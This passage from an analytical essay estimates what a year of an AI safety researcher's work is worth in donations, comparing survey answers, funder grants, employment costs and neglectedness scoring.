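A commenter from MATS pointed out that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one more place to the program, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000 per place. Kidd has since given a much higher figure of $40,800, which would lower the ratio to about 2.5. If researchers are worth so much more than places cost, it seems MATS should expand.

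Another commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because the last person MATS admits is worse than the typical one, and most fellows have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading or taking part in community institutions that someone had to pay for. The first commenter agreed that "creating" a researcher could mean only recruiting and retraining someone, or could include everything that made that person a good candidate.

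The commenter from MATS was less worried that the last fellow admitted would be worth less than the typical one. Mentors choose fellows by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, and one more place sometimes lets MATS take on a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. If applicants formed a single ranking, the commenter would have valued the last fellow at perhaps under 80 percent of the typical one and lowered the ratio to three or four.

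The share of fellows who become researchers because of MATS matters more. If an added researcher is worth $125,000 and a place costs $40,800, expansion pays only if that share is at least about a third. That is possible, but it's several times the 5 to 10 percent that Holton and Yagudin estimated for AI Safety Camp.

### Two answers from the Long-Term Future Fund

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), a forum user asked the fund's grantmakers how much extra money the field would need in 2028 to be better off than with one more full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. In one of two replies, Lauro Langosco gave a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million as a 90 percent interval, adding that a lot depends on the researcher.

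Daniel Eth gave a derivation. It starts from the researcher whom funders would only just consider worth funding, at a cost of about $100,000 a year. Eth then discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, in line with long-run stock returns after inflation. Paying $100,000 a year forever is equivalent to

$100,000 / 0.10 = $1 million in 2023,

and that sum, invested for five years, grows to

$1 million × 1.1⁵ = $1.6 million in 2028.

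Eth rounded this to between $1 million and $2 million for someone about as good as the marginal researcher. Eth thought "a decent number of people" were probably worth ten times as much, and that someone worth a hundred times as much would be rare but conceivable.

The derivation assumes that the researcher works forever at a constant annual cost. Eth acknowledged both simplifications, noting that a career ends at retirement or when AI takes over the work. The table shows how the answer changes with career length and annual cost, at the same 10 percent rate.

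| Cost and length of career | Equivalent sum in 2028 |
|---|---|
| $100,000 a year, forever | $1.6 million |
| $100,000 a year for ten years | $990,000 |
| $100,000 a year for five years | $610,000 |
| $300,000 a year for ten years | $3.0 million |

The last row uses the invented researcher's employment cost. Her value comes out at three times that of someone on $100,000 for the same ten years because she costs three times as much. Eth's method assumes that the marginal researcher is worth exactly what she costs and turns that cost into a lump sum, so it can't show that a researcher is worth more than her cost. The larger figures depend on the multipliers of ten and a hundred, for which Eth gave no calculation.

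In a footnote, Eth also pointed out that someone barely worth funding may be worth much less on net, since funding them costs money. Eth thought the total was still a good rough guide because few people are just barely worth funding.

Eth's assumption that AI safety would still have one major donor in 2028 also looks wrong now. Eth warned that new billionaires could make extra money much less valuable. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a funder digest whose figures are often best guesses, now expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. If an extra dollar in 2028 does half as much good as Eth assumed, the estimate doubles to $3.2 million. Eth also noted that money might become more useful if AI lets funders buy good research labor directly.

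### A model of one career

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, takes the opposite approach and starts from the good that research does. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and earning to give, wanted a skeptical lower estimate. The model can be written as

lives saved = p × r × log₂(1 + q/Q) × c × N.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| p, chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
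| r, share of that risk removed by each doubling of all research so far | 5% |
| q, the new researcher's output, in average researcher-years | 1.7 |
| Q, the field's total output, in the same unit | 15,000 |
| c, share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| N, present and future people at stake | 90 billion |

The output is small because Hazem assumes a short career, starting in 2029 and lasting 3.6 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, after which the research no longer matters. Hazem also counts a new researcher as 0.3 of an average one for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two.

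The model then converts lives saved into donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, which save a life for about $4,000. Hazem raises this figure to $5,400 because AGI might soon end poverty anyway, or kill the people the charities had saved. The career comes out as equivalent to donating $13.6 million. Someone would have to give $5.1 million a year to match it.

Multiplying the inputs gives about 1,660 lives, or $8.9 million, which doesn't quite match that result. The calculator probably used a risk reduction of 7 percent per doubling, which Hazem mentions in a reply to a commenter, instead of 5 percent. Using 7 percent gives $12.5 million. The choice matters because nobody has measured this number. Hazem took the range of 5 to 10 percent from a forum comment and was less confident in it than in any other input.

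In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a larger mistake. Hazem had attributed the 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe to Samotsvety, whose published estimate was 25 percent. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AGI would arrive, which didn't exist. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, added a disclaimer that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. The member thought the remaining defaults looked reasonable. Changing only the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent raises the estimate from $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. Using the 0.38 percent that forecasters with strong track records gave in a 2022 tournament lowers it to about $2.5 million.

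The 30 percent for c is a judgment call. Hazem supports it with figures showing that applications to MATS grow by 80 percent a year while the number of working researchers grows by 25 percent. Those figures seem to be evidence against it, because if applicants are increasing faster than jobs, a new graduate who gets a job is more likely to have taken it from a similar applicant.

Two critics thought the model left out the most important possibility, that the work does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that even useless research does damage by drawing attention away from better work, and that the hard part is making the effect positive. Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested adding a 10 percent chance that research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which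 would cut the result by only a fifth. A 30 percent chance of harm would cut it by 60 percent, and a 50 percent chance would reduce it to zero.

Even if Hazem's result is correct, it values a researcher's time in donations to GiveWell, not donations to AI safety. McAleese, who had assumed that a researcher on $50,000 did about as much good as a $50,000 donation, first took the post as a reason to favor research over giving money to the field. Another reader pointed out the distinction, and McAleese agreed. If a $300,000 donation to a safety nonprofit pays for an equally good researcher for a year, then by the model's logic that donation is also worth as much as $5.1 million given to GiveWell. The researcher's year is still worth only $300,000 in safety donations, however high the chance of catastrophe. It is worth more only if money can't easily buy another researcher like her.

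### What funders paid for a year of work

The Long-Term Future Fund has published examples of grants near its funding cutoff. They are better evidence than a survey answer, since the fund had to decide whether to spend the money. The examples are fictional, blended from real applications to protect applicants' privacy.

The 2023 examples come from the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which sorts them by how much the fund would need to raise over six months before it would fund them. The 2024 examples come from the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which covers applications the fund narrowly accepted or rejected.

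| Example | Grant | Per person-year | Six-month budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer scientist, 2023 | $55,000 for 12 months | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Interpretability researcher with a PhD, 2023 | $120,000 for 12 months | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Recent master's graduate, 2023 | $75,000 for 9 months | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Computer scientist changing field, 2023 | $85,000 for 12 months | $85,000 | $7.5 million |
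| Junior software engineer, 2023 | $40,000 for 6 months | $80,000 | $10 million |
| Deception researcher, 2024 | $60,000 for 6 months | $120,000 | Borderline |
| Three people building a benchmark, 2024 | $65,000 for 9 person-months | $87,000 | Borderline |
| PhD student, 2024 | $175,000 for 3 years | $58,000 | Borderline |

Eth's $100,000 a year fits these grants well, but the match is weak confirmation because Eth worked for the fund and used its idea of a marginal grant. The grants are also mostly stipends, so they are more comparable to the invented researcher's $150,000 salary than to the $300,000 it costs to employ her.

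A grant shows only the minimum a researcher is worth to the funder. The theoretical computer scientist was the fund's first choice of the five from 2023 and also the cheapest, because they lived somewhere inexpensive. The fund would presumably have paid more than $55,000. The cost is close to the value only for borderline applications, and the borderline moves with the budget. In mid-2023 the fund raised the score an application needed from 2.5 to 2.9 because donations had fallen while applications had improved. An application scoring 2.7 would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

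Larger funders mostly support organizations, so their grants are weaker evidence of what an individual researcher is worth. These are the 2025 figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for funders with both a total and a count.

| Funder | Total | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.77 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $393,000 |
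| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

The average grant isn't the price of a researcher, because a Coefficient Giving grant may pay for a whole team for several years, while a Manifund grant often covers only part of one person's costs. In April 2025, for example, a donor on Manifund gave $20,000 to Luthien, which McAleese counted as one FTE.

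Dividing the field's grants by its staff gives a rough average. The bulletin's 2025 figures total about $540 million, and McAleese's tables list about 855 FTEs outside companies and governments. That is roughly $630,000 per FTE, twice the invented researcher's employment cost and near the top of METR's range. It is probably too high as a price, because the grants also paid for computing, training programs, later years of work and people McAleese missed.

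The same division for 2026 gives a stranger result, about $1.7 million per FTE. The bulletin forecasts about $1.8 billion, more than three times the earlier figure, while McAleese's growth rates would increase staff by only about a quarter. Part of the increase may not be for AI safety. One Coefficient Giving hiring notice describes its expected $1 billion as covering both AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, though another gives about the same sum for AI alone. Researchers' pay certainly hasn't tripled, so much of the money must be for later years or new kinds of work, or still be unspent.

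Some funding goes into training new researchers. Kairos, which runs training programs, raised $50 million in 2026. If a new researcher is worth $125,000, the figure from Alexander's survey, Kairos would have to add 400 researchers to justify that sum. It has identified about 80 past participants who went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations, and says it was the main route into the field for a very large share of them. Those 80 came from earlier and smaller programs, so adding 400 may still be possible. But funders who would give $50 million to add far fewer than 400 must value a new researcher at more than $125,000.

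### When money waits for grantmakers

Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published an exchange rate between researchers and donations. The nearest thing is its May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which estimates that a new grantmaker would direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million, to pay for "dozens or hundreds of people" working full time. If the money pays for 100 people for a year, each costs $300,000 at the lower figure, the same as the invented researcher, and $1 million at the higher one. That range is too wide to settle the price, and it describes average cost, not what Coefficient Giving would give up to gain one more researcher.

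The post also says that if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Alexander questioned this in a comment, naming five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that some groups were waiting for a review, others wanted a wider range of donors, and some could use the money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's required return.

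An extra dollar to a group in that last position does less good than a dollar Coefficient Giving spends elsewhere. So, as with the leaders' answers, a researcher's value will be higher when measured in donations to the group than in Coefficient Giving's own money.

Even a grantmaker with millions in the bank has to count the $300,000 it would spend on hiring the researcher as a real cost, because that money could still pay for something useful later. If Coefficient Giving spends it next year on something 20 percent less useful than what it could have funded now, the delay costs it the equivalent of $60,000. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a reason to expect some loss from waiting, arguing that organizations need time to grow and can do more with resources today than in two years.

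## Why the answers differ by a factor of ten or more

In 2018 the median leader would have wanted $3 million to make up for losing a typical senior hire. Alexander's median respondent valued a new researcher at $125,000. The sums also cover different lengths of time, since the leaders were thinking of three years' work and Alexander's respondents were probably thinking of a whole career.

### The figures per person-year

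A sum P today is worth the same as a yearly payment a for T years, where

a = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

and r is the yearly discount rate. If the payments never stop, this becomes a = P × r, as in Eth's calculation. For short periods it is simpler to divide, so the table divides three-year sums by three and spreads career sums over ten years at 10 percent. Discounting the three-year sums too would raise them by about a fifth.

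Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a recent example of an employer's cost. The research nonprofit budgeted $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff in 2026, or about $317,000 each. A larger budget of $5.1 million would pay for 16.02, so each extra post costs roughly as much as an existing one. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) instead estimates the value of labor, giving a rough range of $50,000 to $500,000 a year for an engaged member of the effective altruism movement.

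| Figure | As published | Period | Per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's survey, median | $125,000 | Career | $20,000 |
| 80,000 Hours' scoring table | $100,000 | One year | $100,000 |
| Eth's marginal researcher, in 2023 money | $1 million | Forever | $100,000 |
| Junior hire, 2018 median | $450,000 | Three years | $150,000 |
| Engaged member's labor, 2021 | $50,000–$500,000 | One year | $50,000–$500,000 |
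| Forethought's cost per FTE | $317,000 | One year | $317,000 |
| Junior person, 2024 mean | $2.04 million | Career | $332,000 |
| Junior hire, 2018 mean | $1.05 million | Three years | $350,000 |
| AI safety researcher, 2018 median | $2.5 million | Career | $407,000 |
| Senior hire, 2018 median | $3 million | Three years | $1 million |
| Senior person, 2024 mean | $7.31 million | Career | $1.19 million |
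| AI company's offer | $1.2 million | One year | $1.2 million |
| Senior hire, 2018 mean | $7.4 million | Three years | $2.5 million |

Converting the figures to a price per year narrows some gaps and widens others. Eth's $1 million and the $100,000 in the scoring table become the same price. The 2024 mean for a junior person is twice the 2018 mean for a junior hire as published, but per year they are within 6 percent of each other. The two senior means are almost identical as published but differ by a factor of two per year, and Alexander's $125,000 drops to a fifth of the scoring table's price. The highest price per year is still more than a hundred times the lowest.

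The career figures also depend on the discount rate. According to 80,000 Hours, the median leader in 2018 discounted future donations at 16 percent a year. At that rate, the $2.5 million for an AI safety researcher comes to $517,000 a year instead of $407,000.

### Price and surplus

The employers' figures in the table are prices, while the leaders' figures are surpluses. 80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers as the value of hires measured in donations on top of the funding the organizations already had.

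Subtracting a researcher's cost from the value of her work exaggerates disagreements about that value. Suppose one leader thinks the invented researcher's work is worth $330,000 a year and another thinks it is worth $600,000, which is 1.8 times as much. She costs $300,000 a year, so they will report surpluses of $30,000 and $300,000, which differ by a factor of ten.

Conversely, if Alexander's respondents and the leaders were both giving surpluses, adding back a $300,000 salary raises their figures from $20,000 and $150,000 to $320,000 and $450,000, and the ratio between them falls from 7.5 to 1.4. Nobody checked whether respondents had subtracted the salary, though Alexander's figure makes little sense if they hadn't.

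This may also explain why leaders in 2024 valued senior people at four to five times as much as junior ones, as Moss and Sleegers noticed, though senior pay probably isn't four times as high. Say a junior hire costs $200,000 and does work worth $300,000, while a senior one costs $400,000 and does work worth $900,000. The senior hire costs twice as much and does work worth three times as much, but a leader who reported the surplus would correctly value the senior hire at five times the junior one ($500,000 against $100,000).

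A surplus is also a poor measure of how much research gets done. If the nonprofit raised the hypothetical researcher's pay until her surplus was zero, she would still do the same work.

### Which hire the respondent had in mind

The 2018 question was about losing someone already in the job. A new hire is worth less than an existing employee by the cost of a hiring round, which was about $145,000 without a trial in the earlier budget. Subtracting that from $450,000 leaves $305,000 over three years, or $102,000 a year instead of $150,000. If an applicant already has an offer, the employer has already incurred part of that cost. In a forum discussion, 80,000 Hours guessed that this part is about half, which would make the applicant worth $126,000 a year.

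The question's writer explained that leaders can't easily forecast how a future hire will turn out, or remember what they expected of a past one. Asking about current staff avoided both problems, but the writer came to think this was probably a mistake, because the value of current staff differs from the value of a new hire by more than most readers realized.

Whether to use a mean or a median depends on why the answers vary. For example, ten leaders might each value their own latest hire, nine at $150,000 a year and one at $3 million. If all of them are right, the ten hires are worth $4.35 million a year in total, and only the mean, $435,000, reflects that total. If the ten leaders are guessing the value of the same person, the $3 million is probably an error and the median of $150,000 is the safer figure. The surveys mix both kinds of variation. The high mean for senior hires in 2018 reflects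 several large answers rather than one outlier, since 80,000 Hours reports that 9 of the 27 respondents named $10 million or more.

Researchers themselves also differ, in Eth's view by a factor of ten or even a hundred. In a hypothetical group of 100 where 90 are worth $100,000 a year, nine are worth $1 million and one is worth $10 million, the average is $280,000 and one person accounts for over a third of the total. A respondent could answer $100,000, $280,000 or $10 million depending on whether they pictured the typical member, the average or the top researcher. Even a careful description may not help much. A commenter under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* thought that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more.

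### The exchange rate depends on the value of money

A stated exchange rate is a ratio of two marginal values:

E = MV_L / MV_M,

where MV_L is the good that one more year of research does and MV_M is the good that one more dollar does. E can be high because researchers are very useful or because extra money isn't.

Answers depend on which dollars the respondent has in mind. 80,000 Hours pointed out that leaders would have answered differently if asked what they would pay out of their existing budgets. That money already covers salaries and rent, so losing it would hurt far more than missing an extra donation. Even an extra donation may do much less good at a nonprofit that raises money easily than with a good grantmaker.

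The gap is even wider between causes. The same 2018 survey asked leaders to compare donations to four funds. Their median answers implied that a dollar to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety, did about 33 times as much good as a dollar to a global health and development fund. A smaller group who worked on global poverty or animal welfare put the ratio at about three. A researcher worth $150,000 a year in Long-Term Future Fund donations is therefore worth about $5 million a year in global health donations by the leaders' ratio and about $450,000 by the other group's.

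This explains much of Hazem's $5.1 million a year, which is measured in donations to GiveWell's charities. Dividing it by 33 gives about $153,000, roughly the same as the leaders' median surplus for a junior hire, though the match is luck, given the problems with Hazem's inputs. Dividing it by three gives $1.7 million, so the answer changes by a factor of eleven depending only on who compares the two causes.

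### What happens when money becomes plentiful

The value of an extra dollar falls as donors give more, so E can rise even if the researchers don't change. 80,000 Hours described something like this in 2021, when it thought money for reducing long-term risks had grown faster than the number of people able to use it. It preferred a well-suited person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or machine learning engineer, to an extra donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. For leadership roles, the figure was typically over $3 million and often over $10 million.

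The range for supporting roles is exactly eight times the same article's range for an engaged member's labor. Well-suited hires are presumably more useful than the average member, but part of the difference must reflect how little an extra donation seemed to achieve. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founders were among the largest new donors, collapsed the following year, so the same hires should then have been worth less in donations under the formula.

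The money now seems to be coming back. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate that Anthropic's staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity. The company's match, three shares for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff, would add about $53 billion. Both figures assume a price of $95 a share, and the $76 billion total rises or falls by about $8 billion for every $10 change in the price. The total excludes the company's own charitable fund, which held about $74 billion of stock in late November, and the cofounders' pledge of 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls the cofounders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

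Not all of this money will arrive soon. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Stock can also sit in donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no yearly payout requirement. Pollard cites a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, equal to 6 percent of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that would go to AI safety. Global health and animal charities are also hoping for some of it.

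If a tenth of the $76 billion goes to AI safety and donors spend it evenly over ten years, they will add $760 million a year to the $1.8 billion that funders were expected to give in 2026, an increase of 42 percent. If returns to money are logarithmic, an extra dollar will then do 70 percent (1/1.42) as much good as it would without the new money.

| Share of the $76 billion going to AI safety | Money per year | Value of her work | Her surplus |
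|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| 10% | $2.56 billion | $640,000 | $340,000 |
| 30% | $4.08 billion | $1.02 million | $720,000 |

The table starts from the leaders' median for junior researchers, which implies that the invented researcher's work is worth $450,000 a year, and assumes that she still costs $300,000. Because her cost stays fixed, 42 percent more money more than doubles her surplus, even though her research is no better.

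More money would probably also draw more people into the field, which works in the other direction. If total output is V = L^α × M^β, with L researchers and M dollars, the formula becomes

E = (α / β) × (M / L).

The exchange rate then depends only on money per researcher, so it wouldn't change if the number of researchers also rose by 42 percent.

The answer also depends on when the money arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that donations do more good before the Anthropic employees' money arrives than after. If so, a respondent should ask for less money in exchange for the same researcher if it comes today than if it comes in 2028. The difference will be small for large funders, who can spend their reserves sooner, but a small nonprofit usually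 can't spend money it only expects to receive.

### Why pay does not rise to close the gap

If a nonprofit values a researcher's work at $450,000 and pays $300,000, one would expect it to raise its offers until it had all the researchers it wanted. METR and Transluce have done roughly that, but several things keep other nonprofits from doing the same.

Managers' time is probably the most important factor. As the commenter Alex argued, the time managers spend on a new hire can use up most of the surplus, leaving little for higher pay. In the forum discussion, 80,000 Hours described an organization that spends $1 million a year and does $10 million worth of good. Even a hire who adds $1 million raises its impact by only 10 percent, and its senior staff may have better uses for their time than finding such a person. Many organizations in the 2018 survey rated neither money nor talent as a severe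 constraint, which suggests that either management limited their growth or they were happy with their size.

Higher pay also makes candidates harder to judge. Suppose 200 people apply for a job at a nonprofit and 10 of them are suitable. The selection process passes 90 percent of suitable applicants and 5 percent of unsuitable ones, so 49 percent of those who pass are suitable. A large raise brings in 200 more applicants, only two of them suitable, and the share falls to 36 percent. The nonprofit now has slightly more suitable candidates but is more likely to hire an unsuitable one. Even Anthropic worries about this. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

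Some leaders go further and treat low pay as a test of commitment. One respondent in 2017 thought raises wouldn't help because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones." *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (Behar 2019) argues that this confuses willingness to take a pay cut with fitness for the job. Experienced people have more to lose and more often have children and mortgages, so low pay drives away the senior candidates that organizations find hardest to hire. A commenter added that low pay may select for weaker performers as well as dedicated ones.

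Habit also plays a part. Behar cites an analysis of more than 27,000 US nonprofits which found that chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organizations paid and only modestly on performance. About a third of the leaders in 2017 feared that paying a new hire more would mean raising everyone else's salary.

Donors may add to the pressure, though there is less evidence about them. A nonprofit with $3 million a year can employ ten researchers at $300,000 each. If it raises every salary by $150,000, it can employ only six or seven. A donor who judges nonprofits by research per dollar will see a decline unless the better-paid researchers produce about 50 percent more research.

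Behar thinks organizations should pay more anyway. In Behar's example, an organization offers $100,000 for a job that pays $75,000 at other nonprofits and $150,000 at companies, closing a third of the gap. Doing the same for the hypothetical researcher would take a salary of $500,000, near the top of METR's range. If other costs stayed at $150,000, she would cost $650,000 a year. That is well worth paying if her work is worth the $1.3 million implied by the senior median, but not if it is worth the $450,000 implied by the junior one. Behar was much less confident about this strategy for people who could earn $1 million elsewhere.

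### Are the stated values simply wrong?

These obstacles are real, but they make the leaders' figures hard to disprove. A skeptic can argue that pay stays low because the hires aren't worth more, and that the leaders' quick, hypothetical answers were too high.

Actual spending is the best evidence against the skeptic. When METR advertises jobs that probably cost it $436,000 to $653,000 a year, it must expect at least that much value from them. This supports a total value of several hundred thousand dollars a year for a good researcher, about what the junior median implies, but not $3 million or more. No nonprofit in the field seems to pay ordinary researchers close to that much.

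Counteroffers would be informative too. Suppose the invented researcher says she will leave unless she gets a $100,000 raise. A boss who believes in a surplus of $1 million should agree. But if nine colleagues then want the same raise, the ten raises together cost $1 million a year and use up the surplus, so a refusal would be only weak evidence that the boss doesn't believe in it. A one-off payment to keep her would be a better test, provided her colleagues didn't expect one too.

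Behar's proposed survey questions, about how hard it is to fill posts and how pay compares with what candidates could earn elsewhere, would also help. If an organization pays close to market rates and still has empty posts, there is a real shortage. If it pays far less and fills its posts easily, there is no shortage, and a claim that each hire is worth millions looks doubtful. Where pay is low and posts stay empty, only a raise would show whether the cause is a shortage of candidates or the low pay.

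The coming donations offer another test. Leaders' answers should rise after the share sales, and most at the organizations that receive the most, if they track the value of money, but should hardly move if leaders mainly say what sounds good. One weak result of this kind already exists. The smaller groups in the 2024 survey could use a median of $1 million more, against $5 million for organizations at the forum. Moss and Sleegers thought one might expect less well-funded organizations to put lower values on their hires, but the five answers they received didn't show this.

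For now, estimates in the hundreds of thousands of dollars look believable for a year of a researcher's time. Estimates in the millions probably reflect a few outstanding people, a low value placed on extra money, and some error.

### The invented researcher, priced by every method

The table makes all the figures for the invented researcher comparable by starting each one from her $300,000 employment cost. It assumes that survey respondents reported surpluses, and it uses their median answers.

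| Method | Added to employment cost | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' scoring table | – | $100,000 |
| Full employment cost | – | $300,000 |
| Eth's method, if she is only just worth funding | $0 | $300,000 |
| Alexander's survey | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| Cost of refilling her post every four years | $36,000–$48,000 | $336,000–$348,000 |
| Cost of training a new researcher, at $408,000 for four years' work | $102,000 | $402,000 |
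| Leaders, if she is a junior hire | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Leaders, AI safety researcher | $407,000 | $707,000 |
| Leaders, if she is a senior hire | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| Company pay she gives up | $1.05 million | $1.35 million |

Without the scoring table, which sets a flat rate for everyone, the totals differ by a factor of 4.5. The nonzero amounts in the middle column differ by a factor of more than fifty. Using the mean instead of the median for a senior hire would raise her total to about $2.8 million, mostly because a third of leaders named $10 million or more.

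## Which price belongs in a neglectedness estimate

Which of the invented researcher's prices belongs in a neglectedness estimate depends on how the price enters 80,000 Hours' formula for comparing problems.

### The formula and the price inside it

80,000 Hours splits the good that one more person or dollar does into scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

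The inner terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. A commenter under *against neglectedness* defends it anyway, arguing that the three parts are easier to estimate and compare than the whole.

Total resources are

R = M + wL,

where M is the money spent in a year, L is the number of FTEs and w is the price of one FTE. An extra dollar then increases resources by a fraction 1/R, and an extra person by w/R. These move in opposite directions when w rises, because 1/R falls while w/R climbs toward 1/L. A higher price for labor therefore makes the same field look more crowded to a donor and less crowded to someone thinking of joining it.

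The scoring table gives donors and job-seekers the same score. It awards 12 points to a problem with $100,000 a year or one full-time worker, and takes off 2 points for every tenfold increase, so that

score = 12 − 2 log₁₀(R / $100,000).

The table's implied w of $100,000 is the same in every row. (It also has a column for active supporters, who come out at $100 each.)

Counting labor alone, the 1,100 FTEs in the 2025 headcount are worth $110 million at $100,000 each, which gives a neglectedness score of 5.9. At $1.28 million each, roughly what Anthropic spends on an average employee, they are worth $1.41 billion and the score falls to 3.7. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the summed scores of two problems differ by 4 points or more, and treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. The 2.2-point drop could therefore turn a reasonably confident ranking into a close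 call.

80,000 Hours uses whichever column has the lowest score rather than adding money and staff together. In its example of a problem with $10 billion and 1,000 people, it says money dominates and the score is 4. Its own table gives $10 billion a score of 2, but this error doesn't affect the rule.

Taking the lowest score replaces M + wL with the larger of M and wL. The larger of two amounts is at least half their sum, so the rule can make a field look at most twice as neglected as adding would, a difference of 0.6 points. The price per FTE determines whether money or headcount sets the score. AI safety's 2025 grants of about $540 million score 4.5. At $100,000 per FTE, money has the lower score, so the headcount has no effect. Above about $490,000, the headcount alone sets the score.

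### Reworking a table of money and people

Benjamin Todd did add the two together in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), using data for 2019. He priced a year of labor at $100,000, but called this a total guess and warned that it could easily be off by a factor of 10. The table below repeats the sum for the five largest areas, first at the invented researcher's employment cost and then at $1 million, the top of Todd's range of error. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

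| Area | Money | People | Total at $100,000 | Total at $300,000 | Total at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 185 | 133 | 198 | 225 | 318 |
| Movement building, comparing causes, rationality | 26 | 885 | 115 | 292 | 911 |
| AI | 40 | 430 | 83 | 169 | 470 |
| Animal welfare | 55 | 221 | 77 | 121 | 276 |
| Biosecurity | 41 | 96 | 51 | 70 | 137 |

At Todd's price, global poverty has more than twice the resources of AI. At $1 million a person, AI has about half as much again as global poverty. The two are equal when

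40 + 430w = 185 + 133w,

which gives w = 0.488, or about $488,000. AI and animal welfare change places at only $72,000, so Todd's guess of $100,000 was just high enough to put AI ahead.

The price also affects what the movement should do. Todd compared the actual shares with the ones that leaders at a 2020 meeting considered ideal.

| Area | Ideal share | Actual share at $100,000 | Actual share at $1 million |
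|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| Movement building, comparing causes, rationality | 23% | 18% | 33% |
| AI | 28% | 13% | 17% |

Todd concluded that global health was the most over-resourced area, and advised people undecided between it and an under-resourced one to choose the other. At $1 million a person, most of that excess disappears and movement building goes from under-resourced to heavily over-resourced, while AI is under-resourced at both prices.

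The headcounts also have problems. They come from a survey of the movement in which people could name several areas, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100 percent. Someone who runs a local group on weekday evenings can count as a whole person, which probably inflates the 885. Todd also first wrote that the roughly 2,300 people had rated their engagement 5 out of 5, then corrected this to 4 or 5. According to 80,000 Hours, about 6,500 people rated it 3 or higher. If all of them counted, in the same proportions, AI and global poverty would be equal at a price of $177,000 instead of $488,000. But less engaged members presumably give less time, so the full price would be too high for each of them.

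None of this shows how neglected these problems are in the world. Todd left out donors who don't give as part of effective altruism, such as the Gates Foundation, because they could have added billions of dollars. Global health receives $300 billion a year worldwide. To match that, each of AI safety's 1,100 FTEs would have to be worth about $270 million a year, even if the work of every doctor and nurse were valued at nothing. The table can help the effective altruism community decide where its own next person or dollar should go, and the ranking that flips at $488,000 applies only within that community.

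The same price determines whether the movement as a whole looks richer in money or in people. Todd estimated in 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion, and that 7,400 members had an average of 20 working years left. At $50,000 to $500,000 a year, that labor is worth $7.4 billion to $74 billion. The labor and the money are worth the same at about $311,000 a year, or about $200,000 without the $16.5 billion that Todd expected from FTX's founders before FTX collapsed.

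### Counting the same person twice

Todd's totals also count grant-funded staff twice, since part of the $40 million for AI paid the salaries of some of the 430 people. Similarly, adding the hypothetical researcher's employment cost to the grant that covers it would give $600,000 instead of $300,000.

With the first section's correction, which adds only the labor that grants don't pay for, the total becomes

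R = M + wLᵤ,

where Lᵤ is the number of FTEs whom no counted grant supports. If a grant covers half of a professor's time and a university pays for the rest, the professor adds 0.5. Anyone who prices labor above its cost must also add the difference for grant-funded staff, as with the forgone pay of $1.05 million in the invented researcher's case.

With $540 million in grants, the 250 FTEs at AI companies and government bodies as Lᵤ, and no value above cost for the other 850, the totals are:

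| Price of one FTE | Grants plus all 1,100 FTEs | Grants plus 250 FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $650 million | $565 million |
| $300,000 | $870 million | $615 million |
| $1.28 million | $1.95 billion | $860 million |

Using the highest price triples the total without the correction, but raises it by about half with the correction, which is a change of less than 0.4 points on the scoring table. The effect was much larger in the first section's illustration because that example assumed only $100 million in grants.

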